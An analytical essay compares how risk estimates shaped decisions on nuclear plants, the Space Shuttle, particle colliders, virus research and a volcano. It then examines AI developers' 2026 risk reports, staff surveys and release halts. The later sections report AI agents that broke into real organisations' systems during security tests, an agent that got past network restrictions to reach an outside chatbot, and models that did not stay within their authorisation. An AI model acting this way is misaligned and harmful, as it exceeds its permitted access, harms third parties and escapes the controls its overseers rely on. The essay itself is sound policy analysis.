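Rasmussen's team had also worked out which accidents contributed most to the risk. The team found that smaller leaks were more dangerous overall than the sudden rupture of the largest cooling pipe, which engineers had concentrated on, and that human error was important too.

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the commission's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. A later review committee that included Rasmussen called the accident in effect a confirmation of his prediction (Taylor, 1990, *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*). Bartel is more careful, pointing out that the study had identified the right kind of accident but not the exact sequence, and had examined a different reactor design. The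 study's warning had been public for more than three years when the accident happened.

One reason may be that NRC staff had become wary of the method. The commission's statement supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, the general name for such studies, but one official recalled that the decision had "a chilling effect on the staff". After the accident, two major investigations recommended that the NRC use the method more, but change was still slow. Rasmussen's team had also identified a complete loss of electrical power as an important danger, but the NRC didn't issue a rule on it until 1988. Sweden and Germany had done their own risk studies and changed their plant designs in response.

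In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, which succeeded the Rasmussen report and covered five plants. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* explains that the NRC developed a new elicitation process partly because Rasmussen's study had lacked a thorough analysis of uncertainty. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* lists six panels of six to eleven experts each, from reactor manufacturers, national laboratories, universities and the NRC. The experts received training in probability, prepared their own analyses and discussed them before giving separate estimates, which the analysts combined with equal weights.

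The questions were much narrower than "How likely is a disaster?" One question in *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* was whether the heat of an accident would burst a cooling pipe before the molten core broke through the reactor vessel. A burst pipe would release the pressure that might otherwise spray molten fuel from the vessel into the containment building, the last barrier between the fuel and the public.

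The study led Commonwealth Edison to commit to modifications at its Zion plant near Chicago that would make some of the most important accidents in the study less frequent. This is good evidence that the estimates mattered, since the company would have had little reason to make the changes if those accidents had contributed almost nothing to the risk. The review committee says risk assessments at other plants led to better protection against flooding, stronger pump seals and more backup for the systems that supply water.

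Probabilistic assessment also became part of regulation. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant to look for its own weaknesses, and nearly all chose to use this method. A 1995 policy called for its wider use in all regulatory matters, and a 1998 guide explained how to use it when a plant wanted to change its licence conditions.

The NRC warned that NUREG-1150 was "not the sole basis" for regulatory decisions. Among other things, the study left out sabotage and "errors of commission", in which an operator does something harmful rather than failing to act. Operators made such an error at Three Mile Island when they turned off the pumps. These gaps make the estimate of total risk unreliable, but fixing a weakness that the analysts did find can still make a plant safer.

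### The Space Shuttle

The US space agency, NASA, tried fault trees in the 1960s, but the resulting estimates were so uncertain that it began to abandon the method around the time the nuclear industry adopted it. When the shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, NASA had no agreed estimate of how likely such a loss was. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, Feynman reported estimates ranging from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lowest. A risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean losing about one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

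Feynman, a physicist on the investigating commission, also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The disagreement wasn't simply between engineers and managers, since the manufacturer's engineers were about 33 times as optimistic as NASA's own.

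The available evidence ruled out the lowest estimates. The engines had suffered about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three in the second half. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The launch range's safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that destroyed Challenger. Feynman thought that great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000.

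NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people. They wrote in 1985 that the probability of success for a shuttle with a crew was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The 24 successful flights that managers could cite were very weak evidence of a low risk, because even with a 1 in 100 risk per flight, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed. After the loss of the 25th flight, the full record favoured a risk of 1 in 100 over 1 in 100,000 by nearly 800 to 1.

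The decision to launch Challenger didn't depend on either number, and nobody compared a probability of failure with a limit. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to claiming the same safety factor for a bridge with a beam that had cracked a third of the way through. The seals weren't supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working and advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but their managers overruled them.

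NASA's low estimate may still have done harm. Feynman thought it encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. One of them was Christa McAuliffe, a teacher who died on Challenger.

After the accident NASA returned to probabilistic assessment, and its later estimates were close to the engineers' 1 in 100. Shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost, or about one in every 68 flights. Better estimates did not prevent the loss of Columbia in 2003, when a piece of foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Feynman had described the same change in attitude towards cracks in the engines' turbine blades.

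### Particle colliders

Before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York State started its heavy-ion collider in 2000, some people feared that the machine might destroy the Earth. The most discussed scenario involved "strangelets", hypothetical particles of strange matter that might turn any matter they touched into more of themselves. This could happen only if strange matter were stable, some of it had a negative charge, the collider could make it, and a strangelet survived long enough to start a runaway reaction. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

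Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence that didn't depend on theory. High-energy particles from space have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have been destroyed and far more stars should have exploded. Since neither has happened, the risk from the collider can't be very high, but how high it could be depends on assumptions about strangelets.

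| Calculation | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven's reviewers, first version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Brookhaven's reviewers, revised version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| The other group's main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven's reviewers, revised version, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |

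These figures are upper bounds rather than estimates, so the true risk could be zero. But Brookhaven's reviewers described even the bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The other group claimed that its main result made the collider safe to run for 500 million years, or 50 million ten-year runs. With a risk of up to 1 in 50 million per run, the chance of destroying the Earth during that time could be as high as 63%.

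After Kent pointed out such mistakes, Brookhaven's reviewers withdrew the reassuring phrases, relied on the theoretical arguments, and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original version of the review, and he knew of no attempt by the laboratory to seek approval again.

Kent mainly objects that nobody had decided in advance what risk was acceptable. The laboratory chose the physicists, who calculated an upper bound on the risk and then judged it by their own standards. He recommends agreeing on a limit well before any such experiment, with help from experts who have no stake in it.

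Kent also calculates that, to be consistent with the rules on radiation, the chance of destroying the world should be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations count for nothing. With six billion people alive, that is one expected death in about 170,000 years. Because any safety argument might be flawed, none could establish a risk that low. Applied strictly, Kent's limit would stop any experiment for which someone could imagine a catastrophe. His advice to set the limit first is still sound, even if the limit is much less strict.

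CERN, the European physics laboratory, published safety reviews of its Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and 2008. The 2008 review argued that particles from space hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's experimental programmes. By itself, the Earth's survival shows only that the risk from each programme is probably below 3 in 100,000. It is also weak evidence, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Any black holes made by particles from space might also pass straight through the Earth, so the review also used the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. If such stars had been destroyed, people would still be here to notice. The review concluded that there was no reason for concern, but it didn't compare a probability of catastrophe with a limit. CERN started the collider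 in September 2008.

### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In 2011, two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams hoped to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape.

In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated from records of infections in US laboratories that each laboratory had about a 0.2% chance per year of someone being infected. Allowing for the chance that the infection would spread, they estimated that each laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic, or 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per year. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied that an infection should spread beyond his own laboratory less than once in 33 billion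 years, which is more than three million times lower than the bottom of their range.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of starting point. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of many laboratories, while Fouchier made large reductions for his laboratory's extra precautions, such as vaccination, protective equipment and quarantine. Multiplying such reductions is risky because, as with the two pumps, the precautions may not fail independently. A worker who doesn't realise she has been exposed won't report it, so neither quarantine nor early treatment will help. Fouchier was probably right that his laboratory was safer than average, but an estimated interval longer than the age of the universe should have made readers suspicious, as the 1965 reactor estimate did.

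In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. Several accidents at government laboratories that summer, including one with anthrax, had drawn attention to the danger. The government commissioned its own risk assessment only after the pause began, so the assessment can't have caused the pause.

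Gryphon Scientific completed the assessment in 2016. It found too little data on human error in laboratories to give reliable absolute probabilities, so it mostly compared the altered viruses with existing ones, which helped show which experiments would add the most danger. A government advisory board then concluded that only a small share of the research needed extra oversight. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began having reviewers judge whether a project's benefits justified its risks. It set no maximum acceptable probability, so no one had to decide whether Fouchier or his critics were right.

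A broader policy followed in May 2024. It was due to take effect a year later, but in May 2025 a presidential order halted funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a replacement. Neither the policy nor the order included a numerical risk limit.

### The Montserrat volcano

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, a British territory, began erupting in 1995. Officials repeatedly had to decide which areas to evacuate and when people could return. In June 1997, flows of hot gas and rock killed 19 people, most of them in areas that officials had told people to leave.

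The scientists advising the government used Cooke's model to combine their judgements, such as their estimates of the chance that a flow would reach a particular valley within the next year. Analysts put the answers into a simulation that estimated the risk of death for people in each area, and compared the results with more familiar risks such as hurricanes. For many years the scientists repeated the exercise about every six months to advise the authorities, who drew the boundaries.

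Such numbers are useful to an official. Suppose there is a 3% chance that a flow will reach a village in the next year and kill everyone there. If residents may enter for only eight hours a day, each person's risk falls to about 1%, even without warning. A farmer might accept that risk to tend his animals, and the official can compare it with the risk a mile farther away.

Nobody can prove that the authorities would have drawn different boundaries without the estimates, because they also had direct observations and knew how the volcano had recently behaved. But conditions were unusually good for the estimates to influence decisions. The scientists answered questions that matched the officials' choices, and they did so before each decision. Officials could also move a boundary, so they weren't limited to evacuating the island or doing nothing. The scientists could also compare their forecasts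 with what the volcano did.

### What separates the cases where numbers mattered

The three tests of whether a number changed a decision give different results for these cases, and even for different parts of the same study.

| Estimate | Rule set before the number? | Number known before the decision? | Would another number have changed the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton's three in a million | No record of it | No record of it | Unlikely, though a finding that air would burn probably would have |
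| Rasmussen's overall risk | No | After many plants were running | No clear sign |
| Accident estimates for Zion | No strict limit | Yes | Probably |
| Shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000 | No | Yes | Not for the Challenger launch |
| Brookhaven's bounds | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Virus assessment | No numerical limit | After the pause, before the new policy | Perhaps which experiments needed oversight |
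| Montserrat | No strict limit, but regular comparisons | Yes | Probably for some boundaries |

Estimates could therefore be useful without a strict limit. At Zion and on Montserrat, they helped decision-makers choose between specific measures, such as changing a cooling system or closing a valley. The shuttle estimate of 1 in 100,000 and Rasmussen's overall figure supported claims that whole programmes were safe. Even much higher figures would not have identified what to repair, and the only obvious response would have been to stop programmes that their managers wanted to continue.

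Experts could also check the useful estimates against experience. Engineers see pumps fail and volcanologists see flows stop short of a village, so they can correct their estimates before a disaster. The figures of one in a billion or less came from arguments that nobody could test this way.

Officials were also more willing to listen to risk estimates after a recent accident or disaster. American regulators largely neglected Rasmussen's findings until Three Mile Island, the pause in virus research followed a summer of laboratory accidents, and the regular assessments on Montserrat came after the 19 deaths. In these cases, officials acted only after something had gone wrong, and the estimates then helped them decide what to do next.

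## What AI developers have done with risk estimates

The clearest public case of a developer using elicited judgement in a release decision is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic had to judge whether the model could do the work of the company's own researchers. Such a model might accelerate AI progress beyond anyone's ability to make it safe, so a "yes" would have called for much stronger safeguards. Anthropic asked its staff because its tests could no longer settle the question.

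### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains why the tests were no longer useful. One set used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out the possibility that a model matched an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

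Eleven of the 16 people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic messaged the other five and said afterwards that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

The testing organisation METR agreed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not show it. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one of the five people asked a second time never directly answered the question.

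The 50% option was the most serious fault, because 16 people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same result as 16 who thought it was 0.1%. The first answers were also compatible with a fairly high average estimate, about 26% if the eleven had meant 10% and the five had meant 60%.

Anthropic also checked only the answers that implied danger. Suppose four of the 16 respondents really think the chance is above 50%, but one of them answers low by mistake and two of the other twelve mistakenly answer high. A company that checks only the five high answers will correct the two mistaken ones but miss the mistaken low answer, so it will report three high answers instead of four. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five respondents it checked, but METR had read only summaries of the conversations.

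The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Staff were told at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the capability in or out. METR thinks this may have made low answers somewhat more likely. The key question was also in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

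Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument, because a model could be dangerous without fully replacing researchers. If it ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still become much faster. This possibility is hard to dismiss because the staff surveyed estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Doubling productivity doesn't double the pace of progress, since experiments also need computing power, but it is a large change for a model that supposedly poses very little risk of this kind.

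The most useful survey answers were qualitative. Staff said the model couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself and lacked enough knowledge of the company to set priorities. An outsider with access to the model could check these claims, and a later survey could test whether they still held.

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Much of that evidence became available only after the release. Anthropic was probably right about the model, but it had not published enough to show that it knew this at launch.

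The review had its own weakness, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not, and it removed nothing from the text. METR wants future agreements to let a company redact sensitive details but not block a review.

The survey does fairly well on two of the three tests of whether an estimate affected a decision, because Anthropic defined the threshold and collected the answers before the launch. Nobody outside the company knows whether different answers would have changed the outcome. Five people gave answers that pointed to danger, and Anthropic questioned them. It may have had good reason to, but the process would be easier to trust if the company had said beforehand how many such answers would delay the launch.

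### Better questions, and what came next

METR recommended that Anthropic's survey add an option such as "Very unlikely (<1% chance)" or let respondents enter any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and details of how long each person had used the model and with what access. Anthropic could remove the bias in its follow-ups by questioning every respondent or a random sample. It could also survey some outsiders, because all 16 respondents worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

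By April, Anthropic was at least reporting its results differently. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, the company asked 18 staff about Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic published these numbers while saying it suspected they would fall if it clarified the question.

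If those were five different people, they made up 28% of the group, compared with 31% who first gave a high answer about Opus 4.6. The April result looks more alarming than "none of the participants" mainly because Anthropic published the first answers this time. METR sent Anthropic a list of its objections on 25 March, but it isn't clear whether that prompted the change. The samples are too small to show a trend, but it is odd that a far stronger model drew about the same share of high answers. Staff may have interpreted the question in different ways both times.

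Outsiders knew little about other staff surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that there was virtually no public information about how Anthropic had measured Mythos Preview's effect on productivity. The survey result was almost the only direct public evidence of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but outsiders didn't know what question the staff had answered.

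In its August risk report, Anthropic put more weight on a new test, which thezvi describes. Models have to find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview can reliably diagnose. Model 2, the unreleased internal system, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. That figure is also a judgement, but Anthropic stated it before any model reached it, so outsiders will notice if the company changes it.

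However, Anthropic was less sure of its August conclusion than of earlier ones. Its explanation, quoted by Axios, was that its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. When tests stop working, expert judgement matters more, and so does asking experts for actual probabilities.

### Ratings in words

In its February report, Anthropic gave verbal ratings to four risks. It rated sabotage by AI models and the production of known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", automated research "very low", and the production of new kinds of weapon "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The ratings applied both to the risk Anthropic's own models added and to the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

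The ratings for harm from misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, began earlier with the practice report *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

| Date | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
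| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

Readers can see that the risk rose but not by how much. If "very low" means anything below 0.1%, the risk could have grown ninetyfold, from 0.001% in February to 0.09% in April, and still have been called "very low". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) partly explains why the company was more worried in April. The company had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and admitted that the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models.

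Verbal risk ratings are especially hard to use when an analyst has to multiply them. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that Anthropic's August analysis divides misalignment into types and treats the risk from each as the product of three factors: how likely it is to occur, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the company would fail to prevent. For hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere, Anthropic rates the first factor "very low" and the third "somewhat low", and the post reports finding no rating for the second.

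If "very low" means 0.01% to 1% and "somewhat low" means 10% to 30%, their product could be anywhere from 0.001% to 0.3%. That is a 300-fold range, and it does not yet include any estimate of the size of the harm. Numbers would let Anthropic's readers see this uncertainty, though they would not remove it.

In February, Anthropic said it had not stated a probability partly because its staff had no consensus on how likely automated research was to cause a catastrophe. Disagreement is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but the company could publish the range of its staff's answers.

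In August, Anthropic gave rough numbers for one danger, new biological or chemical weapons far more harmful than Covid-19. According to thezvi, it estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given state or group would try to make one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody would then use the weapon or let it escape. Multiplying these gives a chance per decade of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one actor, and between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 for ten. The ten-actor figures match the lowest and highest totals that thezvi quotes.

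Numerical estimates let critics dispute specific steps more precisely than they could dispute the word "low". Thezvi objects that Anthropic believes secret weapons programmes probably exist, so the chance of an attempt can't be only 10% for every actor. If one of the ten actors were certain to try, the highest total would almost double, from 2% to 3.8% per decade.

The range also matters for decisions. In February, Anthropic cited an estimate that Covid-19 cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output. If a new weapon did ten times that damage, the expected loss would be about $0.7 billion a year at the bottom of the range and about $280 billion at the top. Some safeguards would be worth buying only if the true probability were near the top, and a developer would still have to estimate how much of the danger comes from its own models.

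### Passing a cost-benefit test

In February, Anthropic concluded that its development and release of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because this work kept the company in a position to do useful things. The benefits it listed were discounts of 70% to 75% for non-profit organisations, help for scientists, safety techniques that other developers could copy, and better-informed advice to governments. It did not assign a total value to these benefits or a probability to the harms.

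The hardest part of the calculation is the effect on other developers. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might help rivals advance, since they can train on the models' outputs, learn from its ideas or attract investment by pointing to its success. It thought this could make the world more dangerous by leaving less time for safety research, or safer by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and said it was not obvious which effect was larger. Anthropic can still judge its work worthwhile without knowing whether one of its main effects is good or bad, but it should be much less confident than the word "pass" implies.

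Anthropic also wrote that its argument would depend more on the benefits if the risks rose. The risks rose in August, and the conclusion stayed the same. According to a report carried by Webull, the company acknowledged that the balance of risks and benefits could shift as its systems became more capable. It would help if the company said in advance what would shift it. For example, it could say that a "medium" rating for misalignment would fail the test until someone outside the company had checked the benefits. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can already order an outside review of the whole report, but The Next Web notes that the trust had not asked for one in August.

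### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic said it raised the misalignment rating in August because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". It said its own arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. This resembles the correction that Ord and colleagues recommend for arguments that may be flawed. Senior people at Anthropic argued on both sides, which is known only because the company had a Claude model review a draft of the report and published the review.

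Anthropic's own models had caused some of those incidents. During security tests, they broke into the systems of three real organisations without the company noticing, and Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published a letter to Anthropic demanding the logs. Anthropic had found the three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, which would be a rate of about one in 47,000. But Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company hadn't said which models and dates the runs covered, or whether it could rule out other cases. Without those answers, nobody can use the figure to estimate how often this will happen again.

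The higher rating had no obvious effect on the pace of work. Axios reported that Anthropic was not broadly slowing development. Thezvi knew of no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", and an undefined rating is hard to tie to a particular action.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Model 2 is easily mistaken for such an action. The company explained, as mentioned earlier, that the model was only an exploratory version. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-written summary, instead claims that Anthropic withheld it because of increased concern about these risks. Thezvi suggests other possible reasons, including danger and a wish not to speed up rivals, but has no direct evidence for them.

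Anthropic took one precaution with Model 2 that fits its risk assessment better. Before letting its staff use the model widely, the company held a short review and tried the model in parts of the business with stronger controls. The choice was between specific measures, as at the Zion nuclear plant, so a risk estimate could realistically affect it.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The company says its models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one. The new wording may be justified, since a model can be helpful without making an attack much more likely. But Anthropic made the change when its models were close to meeting the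 old threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether it did so because of the evidence or because the old rule had become inconvenient.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mainly on capability thresholds. OpenAI's safety framework has two main levels, "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

This approach produces clearer decisions than Anthropic's ratings, because each level comes with safeguards. But it gives less information about the total danger than Anthropic's reports, which cover all the company's models together, including those used only internally, and discuss how well its safeguards work. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Neither approach gives a board or the public an overall probability of catastrophe to compare with a limit.

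### What set off the halts of 2026

Developers held back or restricted several models in 2026. In the first of these decisions, which Thezvi describes in *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected customers in April because the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment "very low" and did not rate the risk from cyberattacks. Anthropic's strictest release decision of the year therefore had little to do with its risk ratings.

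Axios reported that in August OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company decided on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. The threshold changed how OpenAI released the model but delayed the release only briefly.

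OpenAI has twice paused training after accidents. In July, hundreds of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, it announced a broader pause that also covered evaluations and other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI did so because an agent had got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier cases of agents probing US government websites.

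Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation.

| Decision in 2026 | What set it off |
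|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview | Evidence of the model's ability to find software flaws |
| OpenAI slows the release of GPT-6 Astra | Evidence that could not rule out critical cyber abilities |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | An incident, the attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Probably incidents, the break-ins during tests |
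| OpenAI pauses training and tool use | Incidents in which agents went outside their limits |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Test results on whether the model stayed within its limits |

No developer cited a probability of catastrophe as the reason for any of these decisions, though boards may have seen unpublished estimates. Unlike a probability estimate, a test or incident shows staff what went wrong, such as a faulty network filter, so they know what to repair and can tell when they have repaired it.

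Waiting for incidents before acting works only while the incidents are small. A developer could act earlier by asking experts to forecast them. Before a round of security tests, for example, it could ask how likely an agent is to reach an outside computer within six months, first with the current network barrier and then with a stricter one. If the experts answered 20% and 2%, the developer would have an estimate of how much the stricter barrier would reduce the risk, and within six months it could start checking how accurate the experts' forecasts were.

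### How much doubt is too much

A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability is making a judgement about probability, because nobody can rule anything out completely. The developer means that the chance is too high to ignore, but doesn't state how high it is.

Anthropic used the same reasoning in May 2025 when it put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people drew up plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only internet access scored 25%, and those who could also use Claude scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. That was below Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards, which was 2.8 times. But the 63% had a margin of error of 13 points, and a score of 70% would have reached the threshold. Anthropic said it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for the safeguards.

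In the survey about Opus 4.6, by contrast, a respondent who saw a 49% chance that the model could soon replace a researcher counted as evidence for ruling that out. Anthropic is applying very different standards of proof if it treats a near miss as a reason for caution in one area and a 49% chance as reassurance in another. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as the cost of the extra safeguards, but no one can judge that until Anthropic states the probability it uses as a threshold in each area.

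The probability that justifies extra safeguards depends on their cost and the harm they would prevent. Suppose they would cost $200 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the model has a dangerous ability. The developer should add them if the chance that it has the ability is above 2%. If the harm were only $500 million, the chance would have to be above 40%. A developer could publish a figure like this for each capability threshold without claiming to know the overall probability of a catastrophe.

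### Staff who think the danger is high

Some of the people involved in assessing AI risk have personal estimates that sound much worse than their organisations' ratings. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who has put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, was an internal reviewer of the October 2025 report by Bowman and colleagues, which rated the risk from Anthropic's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, has given a personal estimate of 50%, though not necessarily for the same event. His institute tests developers' models but has no power to block a release.

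Hubinger's estimate is consistent with the report, which covered one company's existing models, while his estimate covers every developer and ten years of progress. If the yearly risk doubled each year and added up to 10% over the decade, the first year would account for only about 0.01%. An honest assessor could therefore rate each of the first few models as very low risk while believing that the risk from the whole industry over the decade was much higher. Anthropic's reports mostly cover its existing models, and thezvi would like them to include projections for future ones, which would let the company use estimates like Hubinger's in its decisions.

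The gap between these estimates and the companies' behaviour may mean that the companies ignore the numbers. Few industries would carry on as usual if a senior safety specialist gave a 10% chance that their product would kill everyone. Salaries, shares and the wish to stay ahead give people at these companies strong reasons to look for arguments to continue. Similarly, thezvi thinks Anthropic can't be objective about the cost-benefit test.

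On the other reading, a high estimate can support taking part in AI development. Suppose an Anthropic employee thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and that it would be 11% if the company closed and less careful developers took its place. She should want the company to continue. If she instead thinks the company's success speeds up its rivals so much that the risk would be only 8% without it, she should want it to stop. Her estimate is 10% in both cases, so it doesn't settle the question, and neither would an estimate of 50%. The decision depends on how much the company raises or lowers the risk, and Anthropic said it was not obvious which it does.

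Developers may make this argument sincerely, but it also serves their interests. As with marginal risk, every developer can make the same excuse, so none of them would stop, however high their p(doom). A company that relies on this argument should publish its experts' estimates of the risk with and without the company, since only these estimates could prove the argument wrong.

The argument also implies that a developer should slow down if its rivals do. Anthropic's policy includes some commitments of this kind, which apply only if the company is confident that its competitors are doing the same. On 12 September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. According to the news agency ANI,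 Anthropic committed to only the evaluators on its own. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment.

Evaluators inside the two companies could check the risk estimates and see whether anyone used them, which outsiders can't do now. But neither company promised to slow down if the other did. That promise would be a better test of whether competition is the reason they haven't slowed down.
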